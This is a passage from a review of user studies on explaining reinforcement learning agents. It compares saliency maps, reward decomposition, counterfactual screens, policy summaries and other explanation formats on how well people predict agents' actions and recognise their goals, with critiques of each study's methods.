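Anderson and colleagues think that the Everything group did badly at decisions 6, 9 and 11 because it had too much information to process. According to this cognitive-load account, interpreting an explanation takes effort that people need for the problem itself.

Several measurements support it. The Everything group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. The researchers also estimated how long the group should have taken by starting with the control group's time and adding the extra time people took with saliency maps alone and with reward bars alone. The Everything group took longer than this estimate at every decision. On a standard workload questionnaire, the group also reported feeling more rushed than the same kind of sum predicted. One participant wrote that it was "confusing all around" to find the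 main factor in the agent's choices.

The Everything group was probably overloaded, but it's less clear that the overload caused the wrong predictions. Participants completed the workload questionnaire at the end of the session, so it can't show whether decisions 6, 9 and 11 were more taxing than the others. The group also did better than every other group at decisions 10 and 12, when it had just as much to look at. As the researchers acknowledge, the Everything group had up to four rows of saliency maps, while the Saliency group had one. Its members may therefore have taken longer because they had more maps to look at, rather than because they found it hard to combine maps with bars.

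This pattern could also be due to chance. If all four groups were equally good at predicting, the control group would come first and the Everything group last on about one decision in 12. Roughly one study in ten would then show this ordering on three or more of its 14 decisions. With about 30 people in each group, the gap between two groups on a single decision has to reach about 25 percentage points to be detectable.

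The participants' comments suggest a third explanation. At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A member of the control group predicted this target because it had the least health. A member of the Everything group predicted a different target, partly because the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). That belief earned marks in the description task. It was true of the agent in general but wrong at decision 6, so learning it would improve someone's description and worsen this prediction. These are only two people's comments, but they show how someone could describe the agent well and predict its action badly without being overloaded.

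Reward bars may also have distracted people from the map. Participants who saw them often predicted a move by imagining what the next set of bars would look like, at about 3.4 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 in the Saliency group. The Rewards group mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups, at 9.1 decisions compared with 11.6 in the control group. But the Everything group didn't differ significantly from the control group on this measure, so inattention to the map doesn't explain its errors.

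Researchers could repeat the study, giving both groups one row of saliency maps and asking about workload after every decision. If overload causes the wrong predictions, they should be most common when reported workload is highest.

### Explanations that refer to consequences

Reward bars show how much reward an agent expects but not what it expects to happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2020) uses a graph of which variables in a game affect which others to explain an action by its consequences. For example, an explanation might say that the agent built barracks to train more soldiers and destroy more enemy units.

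Madumal and colleagues asked 120 online participants to predict what an agent would do in the strategy game StarCraft II. Anderson and colleagues report that the causal explanations did significantly better than the baselines. They also note that participants in their own study could choose any action open to the agent, whereas Madumal and colleagues offered a short list. A list was unavoidable because StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions, but a score on such a test depends on how tempting the wrong answers are.

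Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, tested explanations of trained agents computationally and with people. In the computational test, they found problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations, which is a reason for caution about using them. People's views of how useful causal, descriptive and generative explanations were depended on whether the task was to predict the agent or to understand it. This is consistent with the difference between descriptions and predictions in the strategy game, although it concerns people's opinions rather than their accuracy.

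Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also explain an action by its consequences, but nobody has to draw a causal graph. They train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. Its training target is:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c, such as a dangerous object, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from a penalty, so the value is high near the source whether the source is good or bad. The maximum is calculated as if the agent would head for that source from then on, even if the source is a danger the agent will avoid. An influence therefore measures how near and how strong a source is more than it forecasts what the agent will experience. Reward decomposition avoids this assumption by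 following the agent's actual choices.

The program explains why the agent went up and not down by simulating both paths and averaging each influence along them. It then states the main difference in a sentence, for example that going down passes through "regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles" and that going up feels safer.

The researchers tested this with 81 people in MiniGrid. The agent had to get round an obstruction to a green square by going up or down, and some of the coloured shapes along the way were dangerous. Each participant made three predictions. The experimenters made sure the first was wrong by choosing the dangerous shape after the participant had answered. Everyone then saw the correct route, and most also saw an explanation. The dangerous shape stayed the same for the other two predictions.

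| Explanation | People | Second prediction right | Third prediction right | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiential | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heat map | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Guessing would get both predictions right 25% of the time. The heat map coloured each square by the value the agent assigned to being there, so this study provides no evidence about saliency maps.

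People who saw experiential explanations did significantly better than those who saw no explanations. They also did better than the other two groups, but not significantly. The lead over the Q-value group was only four people.

Experiential explanations may have worked better simply because they named the dangerous object. Anyone who reads that the blue obstacles are dangerous can make both remaining predictions by looking for blue. The Q-value group read something like "9.85 if the agent goes up, 9.69 if it goes down", which doesn't show what to avoid on the next map. A control group that read only "blue squares are dangerous" would show whether comparing the two paths also improves predictions.

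The groups differed more clearly in how they rated the explanations. On a five-point scale for understandability, experiential explanations averaged 4.4, Q-values 3.3 and heat maps 3.0, and both gaps were significant. In their comments, 81% of the experiential group called the explanations useful, compared with 48% for Q-values and 32% for heat maps. The heat-map group liked its explanations least but predicted about as well as the Q-value group.

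The influence predictors only partly capture what drives the agent. Together, they matched the agent's action in 72% of all states and in 83% of states where at least one influence was strong, so the explanations are probably most reliable near a danger or the goal.

### Summaries for a particular kind of viewer

HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips that show important moments. Another approach is to choose the examples from which viewers can best work out the rest of the policy. This requires a theory of how viewers reason. In symbols, the task is to choose a set T of k examples that maximises

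ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Sandy Huang and colleagues took this approach in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2017). They assumed that viewers use inverse reinforcement learning, which means that viewers work out what the agent is rewarded for and then predict what an agent with those rewards would do. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues added a second model, imitation learning, in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). In this model, viewers expect the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar example.

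Suppose a clip shows Pacman turning right towards a power pill. On a new screen, the pill is on the left and everything else is the same. A viewer who uses inverse reinforcement learning will conclude that Pacman values power pills and predict left. A viewer who uses imitation learning may predict right, because the screens look alike.

The two models call for different examples. Under inverse reinforcement learning, each action rules out some of the rewards the agent might have:

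w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Here w lists how much each feature is worth, and μ(s, a) is how much of each feature the agent expects to encounter after action a, with later encounters discounted as in a belief map. Suppose an agent goes left across two blue tiles when it could have gone right across one red tile. Ignoring the discount, this shows that two blue tiles are worth at least as much as one red tile. The program looks for a small set of paths that rules out every reward function under which the agent's policy would not be the best.

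Under imitation learning, the program predicts the action in each unseen state from the examples, giving more weight to similar ones. It then adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever leaves the fewest wrong predictions.

Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on 147 people in two domains. One was an HIV treatment simulator, in which the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs after seeing six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the disease, drug and measurement names so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. The other domain was a grid of coloured tiles whose colours determined the rewards. Participants saw 12 example states for HIV or 24 for the grid, then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The researchers also ran both models on the same summaries and questions.

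| | HIV simulator | Coloured grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer model, summary made for that model | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Computer model, summary made for the other model | 33% | 11–22% |
| People, imitation-learning summary | 45% | 38% |
| People, inverse-reinforcement-learning summary | 33% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV simulator, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar examples, and only one described anything like inverse reinforcement learning. The summary that assumed inverse reinforcement learning therefore did not match how nearly everyone reasoned. With it, participants gave about one fewer correct answer out of nine, a significant difference.

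But the summaries also differed in that one consisted of 12 separate states and the other of short sequences of three states each. Consecutive states tend to resemble one another, so the sequences may simply have covered fewer situations. The HIV result shows that one summary was better for these people, but not necessarily because it matched their reasoning.

On the coloured grid, 27% of participants described something like inverse reinforcement learning and 15% described something like imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Participants who described inverse reinforcement learning got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Since participants chose their own approach, differences in ability or effort may explain some of this gap. Matching the summary to the approach made no difference, even among people who used inverse reinforcement learning.

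People were much worse at predicting the agent's actions than the computer models with a matching summary, but on the grid they were better than the models with a mismatched one. They also used features that neither model included. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. Choosing examples for an idealised viewer can't account for such ideas. Lage and colleagues suggest involving people in selecting examples. They also suspect that people fall back on imitation when a domain is unfamiliar.

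### Trees, text and programs

Another option is to show people the policy itself, if it is simple enough. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, did this with a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The car followed a small decision tree that led to an action after at most three questions about the traffic. The researchers wrote the policy in four formats: the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and better laid-out text, and a program of if-else statements. All four described the policy completely and accurately, so any difference in the results had to come from the format.

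Each of the 231 participants saw one explanation format. They watched a one-minute video of the car, then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next few actions from five options and said how confident they were. They answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them.

The main score rewards people for being confident when they are right:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

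For each question, δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. For example, someone who was wrong with confidence 0.6 before the explanation and right with confidence 0.8 after it gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points on that question.

People who saw the tree did significantly better than those who saw either text. After adjusting for scores before the explanation, the advantage was more than one correct answer out of four. People who saw the program also scored significantly higher than those who saw the simplified text.

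Participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program harder to use than every other format. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people prefer text but predict better with a tree. The ratings support that preference for the simplified text, but the study found no significant preference for the ordinary paragraph over the tree. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

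The advantage of trees may not apply to everyone. The simplified text compared more favourably with the tree or the program among people with little computer science experience than among those with more. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. One participant said that the program made them "second guess" their first answer.

The researchers also varied the opening video, so that half the participants saw the car crash and half saw it reach the finish line. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the car but used the explanations just as well.

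Participants could look at the explanation while answering, whereas people in Anderson and colleagues' study had to remember what they had learned from earlier explanations. With the tree, a participant could answer each question in turn and read off the action, but with a paragraph they had to find the relevant condition first. The result therefore shows which format is easiest to look things up in, which would be useful to someone debugging a car at a desk, but not which format a passenger would remember on the road. Also, few trained agents have policies that can be reduced to three questions.

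### Predicting several agents at once

Prediction gets harder when several agents share a task and each acts on its own view of the situation. In a rescue mission, for example, one robot may put out a fire while two others lift a victim. No robot sees the whole mission, and the robots' separate records don't always show which task finished first.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such a mission as a diagram with one node for each task, labelled with the agents that did it. An arrow from one task to another means the first came before the second. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. The program uses this uncertainty to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. Its answers state that a task "must" come first if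 the order is known, and that it "may" need to if the order is unknown.

The comparison summaries combined the results of applying a single-agent explanation method to each agent separately. In the first study, 20 people used both kinds of summary to answer questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and what order the tasks had to happen in. On average, they answered 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the comparison summaries, a significant difference.

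The second study, with 21 people, tested predictions from the written explanations. Participants did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types of question. The differences were between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, which is very large for a user study and suggests that the comparison was one-sided. The older explanations never mentioned uncertain conditions and could leave out tasks that agents shared, so their readers sometimes lacked the information they needed. The study had no group without explanations, so the older explanations may also have made predictions worse.

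Participants rated the new written explanations higher on all seven qualities in the questionnaire. The diagram-based summaries received significantly higher ratings only for completeness, even though people answered more questions correctly with them. Participants in the diagram study learned their scores before rating the summaries, so the ratings may partly reflect how pleased they were with those scores.

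### A teammate that announces its next step

People should be able to work better with a teammate whose actions they can predict. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this in Overcooked, with a person as one cook and an agent as the other. The agent had two levels, a manager that chose each subtask and a worker that carried it out. The explanation stated only the manager's choice, such as "I want to put onion in pot".

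This intention-based explanation comes directly from the process that controls the agent. In pilot tests, announcing every choice overwhelmed people because the manager made a new one at every time step. The final version gave a message only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the way, and waited at least six seconds between messages.

Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 read explanations on the screen and 10 heard them aloud. Each person played four rounds of 80 seconds. The average score was 125 without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Participants did equally well with text and audio.

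Fernandes and Sardinha say that their study was too small to detect an effect of this size. However, the margin of error around the difference runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for people like the participants, most of whom were experienced gamers.

People who heard the explanations improved by 11.2 points per round, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who had none. The researchers suggest that explanations might help people learn about the agent faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

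The study measured teamwork, not prediction, so we don't know whether the participants could predict the agent better. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds. The manager also sometimes switched to a different subtask partway through one, so some announcements were accurate when the agent made them but didn't predict what it went on to do.

### The results side by side

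The percentages in this table can't be compared across studies, because the tasks and the chances of guessing correctly differ.

| Study | Explanation | Control | Effect on prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson and colleagues | Saliency maps, reward bars or both | No explanation | Mixed. Reward bars helped at three of 14 decisions; people with both explanations did worst at three others |
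| Madumal and colleagues | Causal explanations | Baseline explanations | Significantly better |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Experiential explanations | No explanation, heat maps or Q-values | 86% got both predictions right, against 55% with no explanation (significant) and 63–67% with the others (not significant) |
| Lage and colleagues | Summaries for viewers who imitate | Summaries for viewers who infer rewards | 45% against 33% in the HIV simulator; no difference on the grid |
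| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Decision tree | The same policy as text or a program | Over one more correct answer out of four than with text |
| Boggess and colleagues | Explanations with "must" and "may" | Separate explanations of each agent, combined | Significantly better on all three types of question |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Announcements of the next subtask | No explanation | Not measured; no significant effect on the team's score |

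## User studies of recognising an agent's goals and strategy

Someone who can't predict an agent's next move may still have a good idea of its goal. Researchers have tested this in Ms. Pacman by training agents with different rewards and asking people what each agent's goal was. Huber and colleagues used strategy summaries and saliency maps, while Towers and colleagues used explanations of single decisions.

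### Important clips, with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. All participants first played the game and passed a quiz on its rules. They then watched one video of each agent (regular, power pill and fear-ghosts), made up of five clips of about three seconds. Two groups saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked for being important and different from one another. The other two saw randomly picked clips, in one of ten versions so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky selection. For each selection method, one of the two groups also saw saliency maps laid over the game in green, after passing a quiz on how to read them.

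The participants did the retrospection task (a written description and a choice of objects) for each agent, then the comparison task for each pair of agents. Huber and colleagues expected the choice of clips to matter more than the maps in the comparison task, and the maps to matter more in the retrospection task.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct comparisons, out of 3 | Object score, total for three agents |
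| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 2.13 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps in both tasks. Without maps, people who saw important clips did significantly better at comparing the agents (p = 0.014) and at picking objects (p = 0.008). With maps, important clips raised the object score even more (p = 0.00003), but the difference in comparisons was not significant (p = 0.18). The group with random clips and no maps may have been guessing in the comparisons, since its margin of error (1.34 to 1.91) included 1.5, the score expected from guessing. These figures leave out five people in the retrospection task and 11 in the comparisons who had probably not watched all the videos.

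The object score is a poor measure of whether people recognised the agents' goals. The rubric counted Pacman as a correct answer for all three agents, because each network relies on his position. Someone who picked only Pacman for every agent would score 3, more than the average of any group, without having told the agents apart. Huber and colleagues also counted how often people picked the object each agent was after. The groups that saw important clips did so more often, which is better evidence that the clips conveyed the agents' goals.

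### Why the maps added so little

Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task, though it produced two marginal gains. With random clips, people who had maps got more comparisons right (p = 0.062). With important clips, people who had maps described the agents' strategies better, scoring 2.13 compared with 1.50 without maps (p = 0.088). Anderson and colleagues had found similarly uncertain evidence that saliency maps helped people describe a strategy-game agent.

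Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests, which also allow for harm, would give about 0.12 and 0.18. Among people with random clips, the object score dropped from 1.50 to 0.73, and a two-sided test of that drop would give about 0.07. The evidence that the maps did harm there is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that they helped elsewhere.

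The descriptions were better mainly because people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. This is correct, and the rubric gave a point for it every time. But it is true of all three agents, so it doesn't help anyone work out which one is hunting power pills.

Most participants don't seem to have used the maps much. In the retrospection task, fewer than one in three of the reasons they gave mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparisons. One person wrote that the highlights "didn't seem to help much". Participants could have been influenced by the maps without mentioning them, but the scores suggest they weren't.

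The maps were also hard to follow. The videos ran at 30 frames per second and the agent made a decision every four frames, so viewers saw seven or eight new maps per second. The program blended each map into the next to reduce flickering, and viewers could pause, but some still found the green areas hard to see.

People can easily misread a map even when it is visible. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned what was important had a map that was bright in many places. Some people thought this agent was good because they took the brightness to mean that it was considering more information. Participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research may have read the maps better. In the comparisons, those who saw maps averaged 2.25 with random clips and 2.5 with important clips, while those who saw important clips without maps averaged 1.6. But these groups had only four or five people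 each, so the difference may be due to chance.

The maps may also have contained little information about the agents' goals. Huber and colleagues suspect that the networks did not respond directly to the objects the agents pursued. If all three maps are brightest around Pacman, even an expert who reads them perfectly will learn little about how the agents' goals differ.

### Bars for each kind of reward

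Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition. Participants saw selections made either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected. The groups with bars saw still images, while the others watched short videos, because the earlier study had suggested that moving saliency maps were hard to read.

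The researchers tested 127 people on simulated motorway driving and 159 on Ms. Pacman. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, whichever selection of scenes people saw, even though people with bars saw less of the agents' behaviour than people with videos. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in Ms. Pacman, and only for people without bars. People with bars were not clearly more confident or satisfied than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos.

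Septon and colleagues suggest that combining the two explanations can help when an agent's priorities are close together. Their examples are a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Pacman agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills.

| Agent | Random videos | HIGHLIGHTS videos | Random images with bars | HIGHLIGHTS images with bars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
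| Fast car | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Ghost hunter | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The evidence for this is weak. For the car, the margins of error of the two groups with bars overlap. For the ghost hunter, participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries did just as well without bars as with them, and neither group did better than guessing.

The bars' overall advantage also comes partly from the test itself. Asking which reward an agent values more is close to asking which bar is taller. In Ms. Pacman, the researchers set the correct answers by examining the agents' Q-values as well as their actions, so the answers came partly from the same numbers as the bars. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

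They also say that the bars reflect the agent's true policy, but this is only partly right because they trained each part of the Q-value as if the agent would then do whatever was best for that part. The same method left an agent waiting below the treasure in Juozapaitis and colleagues' example. The bars therefore show what attracts the agent, but they may not correctly predict what it will collect.

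### Screens on which the agent would act differently

*GANterfactual-RL* uses altered images to show what would have made the agent act differently. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, but he does when a nearby ghost is removed from the screen. This suggests that he was avoiding the ghost and had not simply missed the shorter route.

To make these pictures, the researchers sort recorded screens by the action the agent chose. They then train a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Training pushes the network to meet three conditions:

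1. The new picture looks like a real screen from the game.
2. It looks like a screen on which the agent would choose the other action.
3. The network can turn it back into the original, which encourages it to leave irrelevant objects alone.

About half of the method's altered Pacman screens misrepresented what the agent would do. When the researchers fed the screens back to the agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. The rate for an older method by Olson and colleagues was only 20% to 28%.

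Participants saw five important screens for each of three agents, with the action the agent took. A control group saw nothing else. Two other groups could also move a slider to alter each screen, one group using the older method and the other the newer. Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, whether or not they also chose Pacman. This rule is better than the earlier rubric because choosing Pacman alone earns no point.

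The control group averaged 0.8 points out of 3, the group with the older pictures 1.18 and the group with the newer pictures 1.65. The group with the newer pictures scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older pictures (p = 0.038). The older pictures also seemed to help, even though at least 72% of them failed to change the agent's action as intended. People may have learned from seeing which objects the pictures tended to change.

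The exclusions may have made the newer method look better than it was. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and kept all 30 in the control group but only 23 in the group with the newer pictures. One reason for exclusion was that a participant had never looked at an altered screen, and this could not apply to the control group. If careless participants were more likely to be removed from the group with the newer pictures, its remaining members would be more careful on average.

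The pictures did not help people choose the right agent for a task. The three groups were about equally good at saying which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer. The ghost-fearing agent survived for 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as the ghost-hunting agent, but scored 944 points against 2,036. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Knowing that an agent avoids ghosts can therefore lead someone to the wrong choice unless they also know how the game awards points.

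### Comparing the three studies

*GANterfactual-RL* compares the explanations by the share of the maximum score that people achieved: 37% with saliency maps, 50% with altered screens and 60% with reward bars. The 50% figure doesn't match the paper's reported average of 1.65 out of 3, which is 55%. The main problem with the comparison, though, is that the studies used different agents and questions and rewarded guessing differently.

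| Study | Task | Score from guessing | Effect of the added explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huber and colleagues | Pick up to three objects, losing points for wrong ones | −1 for the power pill agent, if picking three at random | No significant gain from saliency maps |
| Septon and colleagues | Say which of two rewards the agent prefers, or neither | 33% | Significant gain from reward bars in both games |
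| *GANterfactual-RL* | Pick up to two objects, with no wrong ones | 7% if picking two at random, 17% if picking one | Significant gain from altered screens |

The effects within each study are more useful than the percentages. Reward bars and altered screens each did better than their own control condition, and saliency maps did not. These results don't show whether bars or altered screens work better, because nobody in these studies compared them on the same task. A developer can make altered screens for an agent that is already trained, but has to train the agent with its reward split into components to get bars.

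### Four goals and four explanations

Towers and colleagues compared kinds of explanation using the same agents and question. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes the rewards and how often each agent received them.

| Goal | Reward | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
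| Eat dots (the ordinary pills) | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 | Every step until caught |

The researchers chose 20 important, dissimilar screens and generated four explanations of what each agent would do on each screen, which made 320 questions. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, so every question got five answers.

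| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | People with three or four right out of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar behaviour | A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | A chart of the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps, with a written summary | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence saying what the agent would do next | 28.7% | 8 |
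| Saliency map | A SARFA map for the chosen action | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | | 25% | 5 |

Only the video and the reward forecast clearly beat guessing. The threshold for this is 29.2% if all the answers are independent. If each person's answers were very similar to each other, the forecast would only just pass. With saliency maps, five people got three or more answers right, the number we would expect among 100 people who had never seen a map.

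### Results for each goal

The video was the only explanation that worked for all four goals, but it worked better for some than for others. People recognised the agent that ate power pills and ghosts 69% of the time and the dot-eating agent 41% of the time. Slightly more than 41% thought the dot-eating agent was after power pills and ghosts. An agent that clears the maze of dots also eats power pills on the way, so a short video can fit both goals.

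The life-losing agent also confused people. They identified it correctly 45% of the time, but 28% thought its goal was power pills and ghosts and 21% thought it was survival. An agent that runs towards a ghost to get caught can look like one hunting it. Pacman eats blue ghosts on contact, so an agent trying to get caught avoids them until they change back, and meanwhile it looks like it is trying to survive.

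The reward forecast worked mainly for the life-losing agent, which people identified 50.5% of the time because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals together, accuracy was about 30%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

In principle, the forecast contained enough information to distinguish the other goals too. A constant reward of 0.5 means surviving, a peak every two or three steps means eating dots, and one or two peaks in 40 steps suggest power pills and ghosts. But participants had to know which rewards went with each goal and work out how often the agent would collect them. They may therefore have failed more because they were not told what the rewards meant than because of the forecast itself. Naming the expected events would avoid this problem but would reveal the goal.

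The written summary could also have introduced errors, because a language model, GPT-4o, wrote it from the numbers. In one example from Towers's development of the method, GPT-4o described a Ms. Pacman forecast as peaking about every six or seven steps. When Towers also gave it the game's reward rules, it listed nine dots over 32 steps for the same forecast, or about one every four steps. A reader who relied on the first summary would misjudge how often the agent expected to eat a dot.

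When shown only the agent's next action, people identified the goal well for the agent trying to survive (46.5%) and about as well as guessing for the others. Towers and colleagues think participants preferred to believe that agents were trying to survive or eat dots. This explains much of the result but probably not all of it, because people chose "survive" less often (about 32%) for agents with other goals. A move away from a ghost may be some evidence that the agent is trying to survive.

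### Wrong answers from saliency maps

For every goal, the answer that people chose most often with a saliency map was wrong:

| True goal | Most common answer |
| --- | --- |
| Eat dots | Eat power pills and ghosts |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat power pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between people and networks. To infer a goal from a map, people have to assume that the network relies on the same objects they would. If it relies on different objects, a correct map will lead many people to the same wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Huber and colleagues' finding that all the networks relied on the area around Pacman, whatever their goals.

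But the pattern is weak evidence that people systematically misread the maps. If everyone guessed at random, the most common answer would be wrong for any one goal about three times in four, and for all four goals about a third of the time. The strongest evidence comes from the life-losing agent, where 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and the next most common answer had 25. Random guessing is unlikely to produce that result, but a general preference for "eat dots" could. The study is better evidence that people couldn't identify goals from these maps than that the maps consistently misled them.

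### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. It leaves out "very unconfident", which people chose no more than 16 times for any explanation.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
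| Similar behaviour | 31% (32) | 49% (92) | 56% (213) | 60% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 31% (72) | 33% (132) | 37% (149) | 35% (31) |
| Next action | 29% (42) | 29% (129) | 30% (172) | 21% (48) |
| Saliency map | 17% (83) | 25% (115) | 24% (143) | 24% (45) |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose at every step from "unconfident" to "very confident". With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose when people saw only the next action. Their figures barely support this, because accuracy was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels and only 57 answers were at the two extremes.

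People's overall ratings were no better a guide to their accuracy. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 and of the video at 3.56, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentence. The reward forecast came last for confidence, ease of use and understanding, but second for accuracy. People rated the saliency map higher than the forecast on all three measures, but did no better than guessing when they used it.

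Satisfaction ratings sometimes agree with accuracy, but they can't replace it as a measure. In the retrospection task, Huber and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with important clips than with random ones (3.63 against 3.17 out of 5 without maps) and also scored better with them. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people shown altered screens understood the agents better than the control group but were less satisfied, possibly because the pictures contained visual errors and took effort to interpret.

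### How much behaviour each explanation shows

The video's success suggests that people recognise goals better when they see what an agent does over time, but the four explanations differed in more than whether they covered future behaviour. The video showed a series of moves and their results, while the next-action sentence gave only one move. Someone who sees Pacman eat a power pill and chase three ghosts needs little explanation to guess his goal.

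A fairer control would be an ordinary video of the agent playing on from the test screen for the same number of seconds. If people did equally well with that, the benefit would come from watching the agent rather than from finding a similar situation in its past. Towers treats the next-action sentence as a baseline, but that sentence describes too little behaviour to distinguish these possibilities.

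The study also tested only one example of each kind of explanation. The result for SARFA doesn't show how people would do with a different saliency method, or with maps over several screens instead of one. Format matters as well, since the study compared a video with a still image and with text. Towers and colleagues report that the explanations or the task confused several participants, and that they would write clearer instructions if they ran the study again. This confusion may account for some of the low scores.

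None of these studies tested belief maps. The video and the reward forecast both concern the future, so their higher scores give belief maps some indirect support. But the video showed what happened in another situation, and the forecast showed when rewards would come but not what they were for. A belief map would show where the agent expects to go from the present state. To test belief maps directly, researchers could use a small game such as Taxi and give one group a belief map and another a saliency map, each drawn as colours on the same grid. The two explanations would then be much more similar in medium and amount of information.

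Goal identification is an awkward test for intention-based explanations because, as Gyevnar and Towers point out, an explanation can't include the full goal without defeating the purpose of the test. "It is going right to eat the power pill and then the ghost" nearly states the full goal. People given this sentence would probably score very well, but mostly by matching its words to one of the options. A harder test would show them the explanation for one screen and ask what the agent will do on another, where the power pill is out of reach.

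### Newer studies in other domains

Most of this evidence comes from one game. Septon and colleagues' driving study is an exception. Some newer studies also use other domains, but they test different kinds of explanation.

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent that had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a small grid world, then judged whether an updated version was better. Seeing the old and new versions side by side, in situations chosen to contrast them, helped people judge the update. This applies agent comparison to the practical question of whether retraining has improved an agent, and it fits the earlier results for summaries that show where two agents disagree.

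*CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents with graphs of causes and effects. Participants with a graph for the particular decision correctly answered more multiple-choice questions about the agent's strategy. One participant said that the graph's links from cause to effect made them more confident about predicting the agent's next moves than SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The paper describes these results as exploratory, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the four-goal study. Another participant found the graph's feedback loops hard to understand at first.

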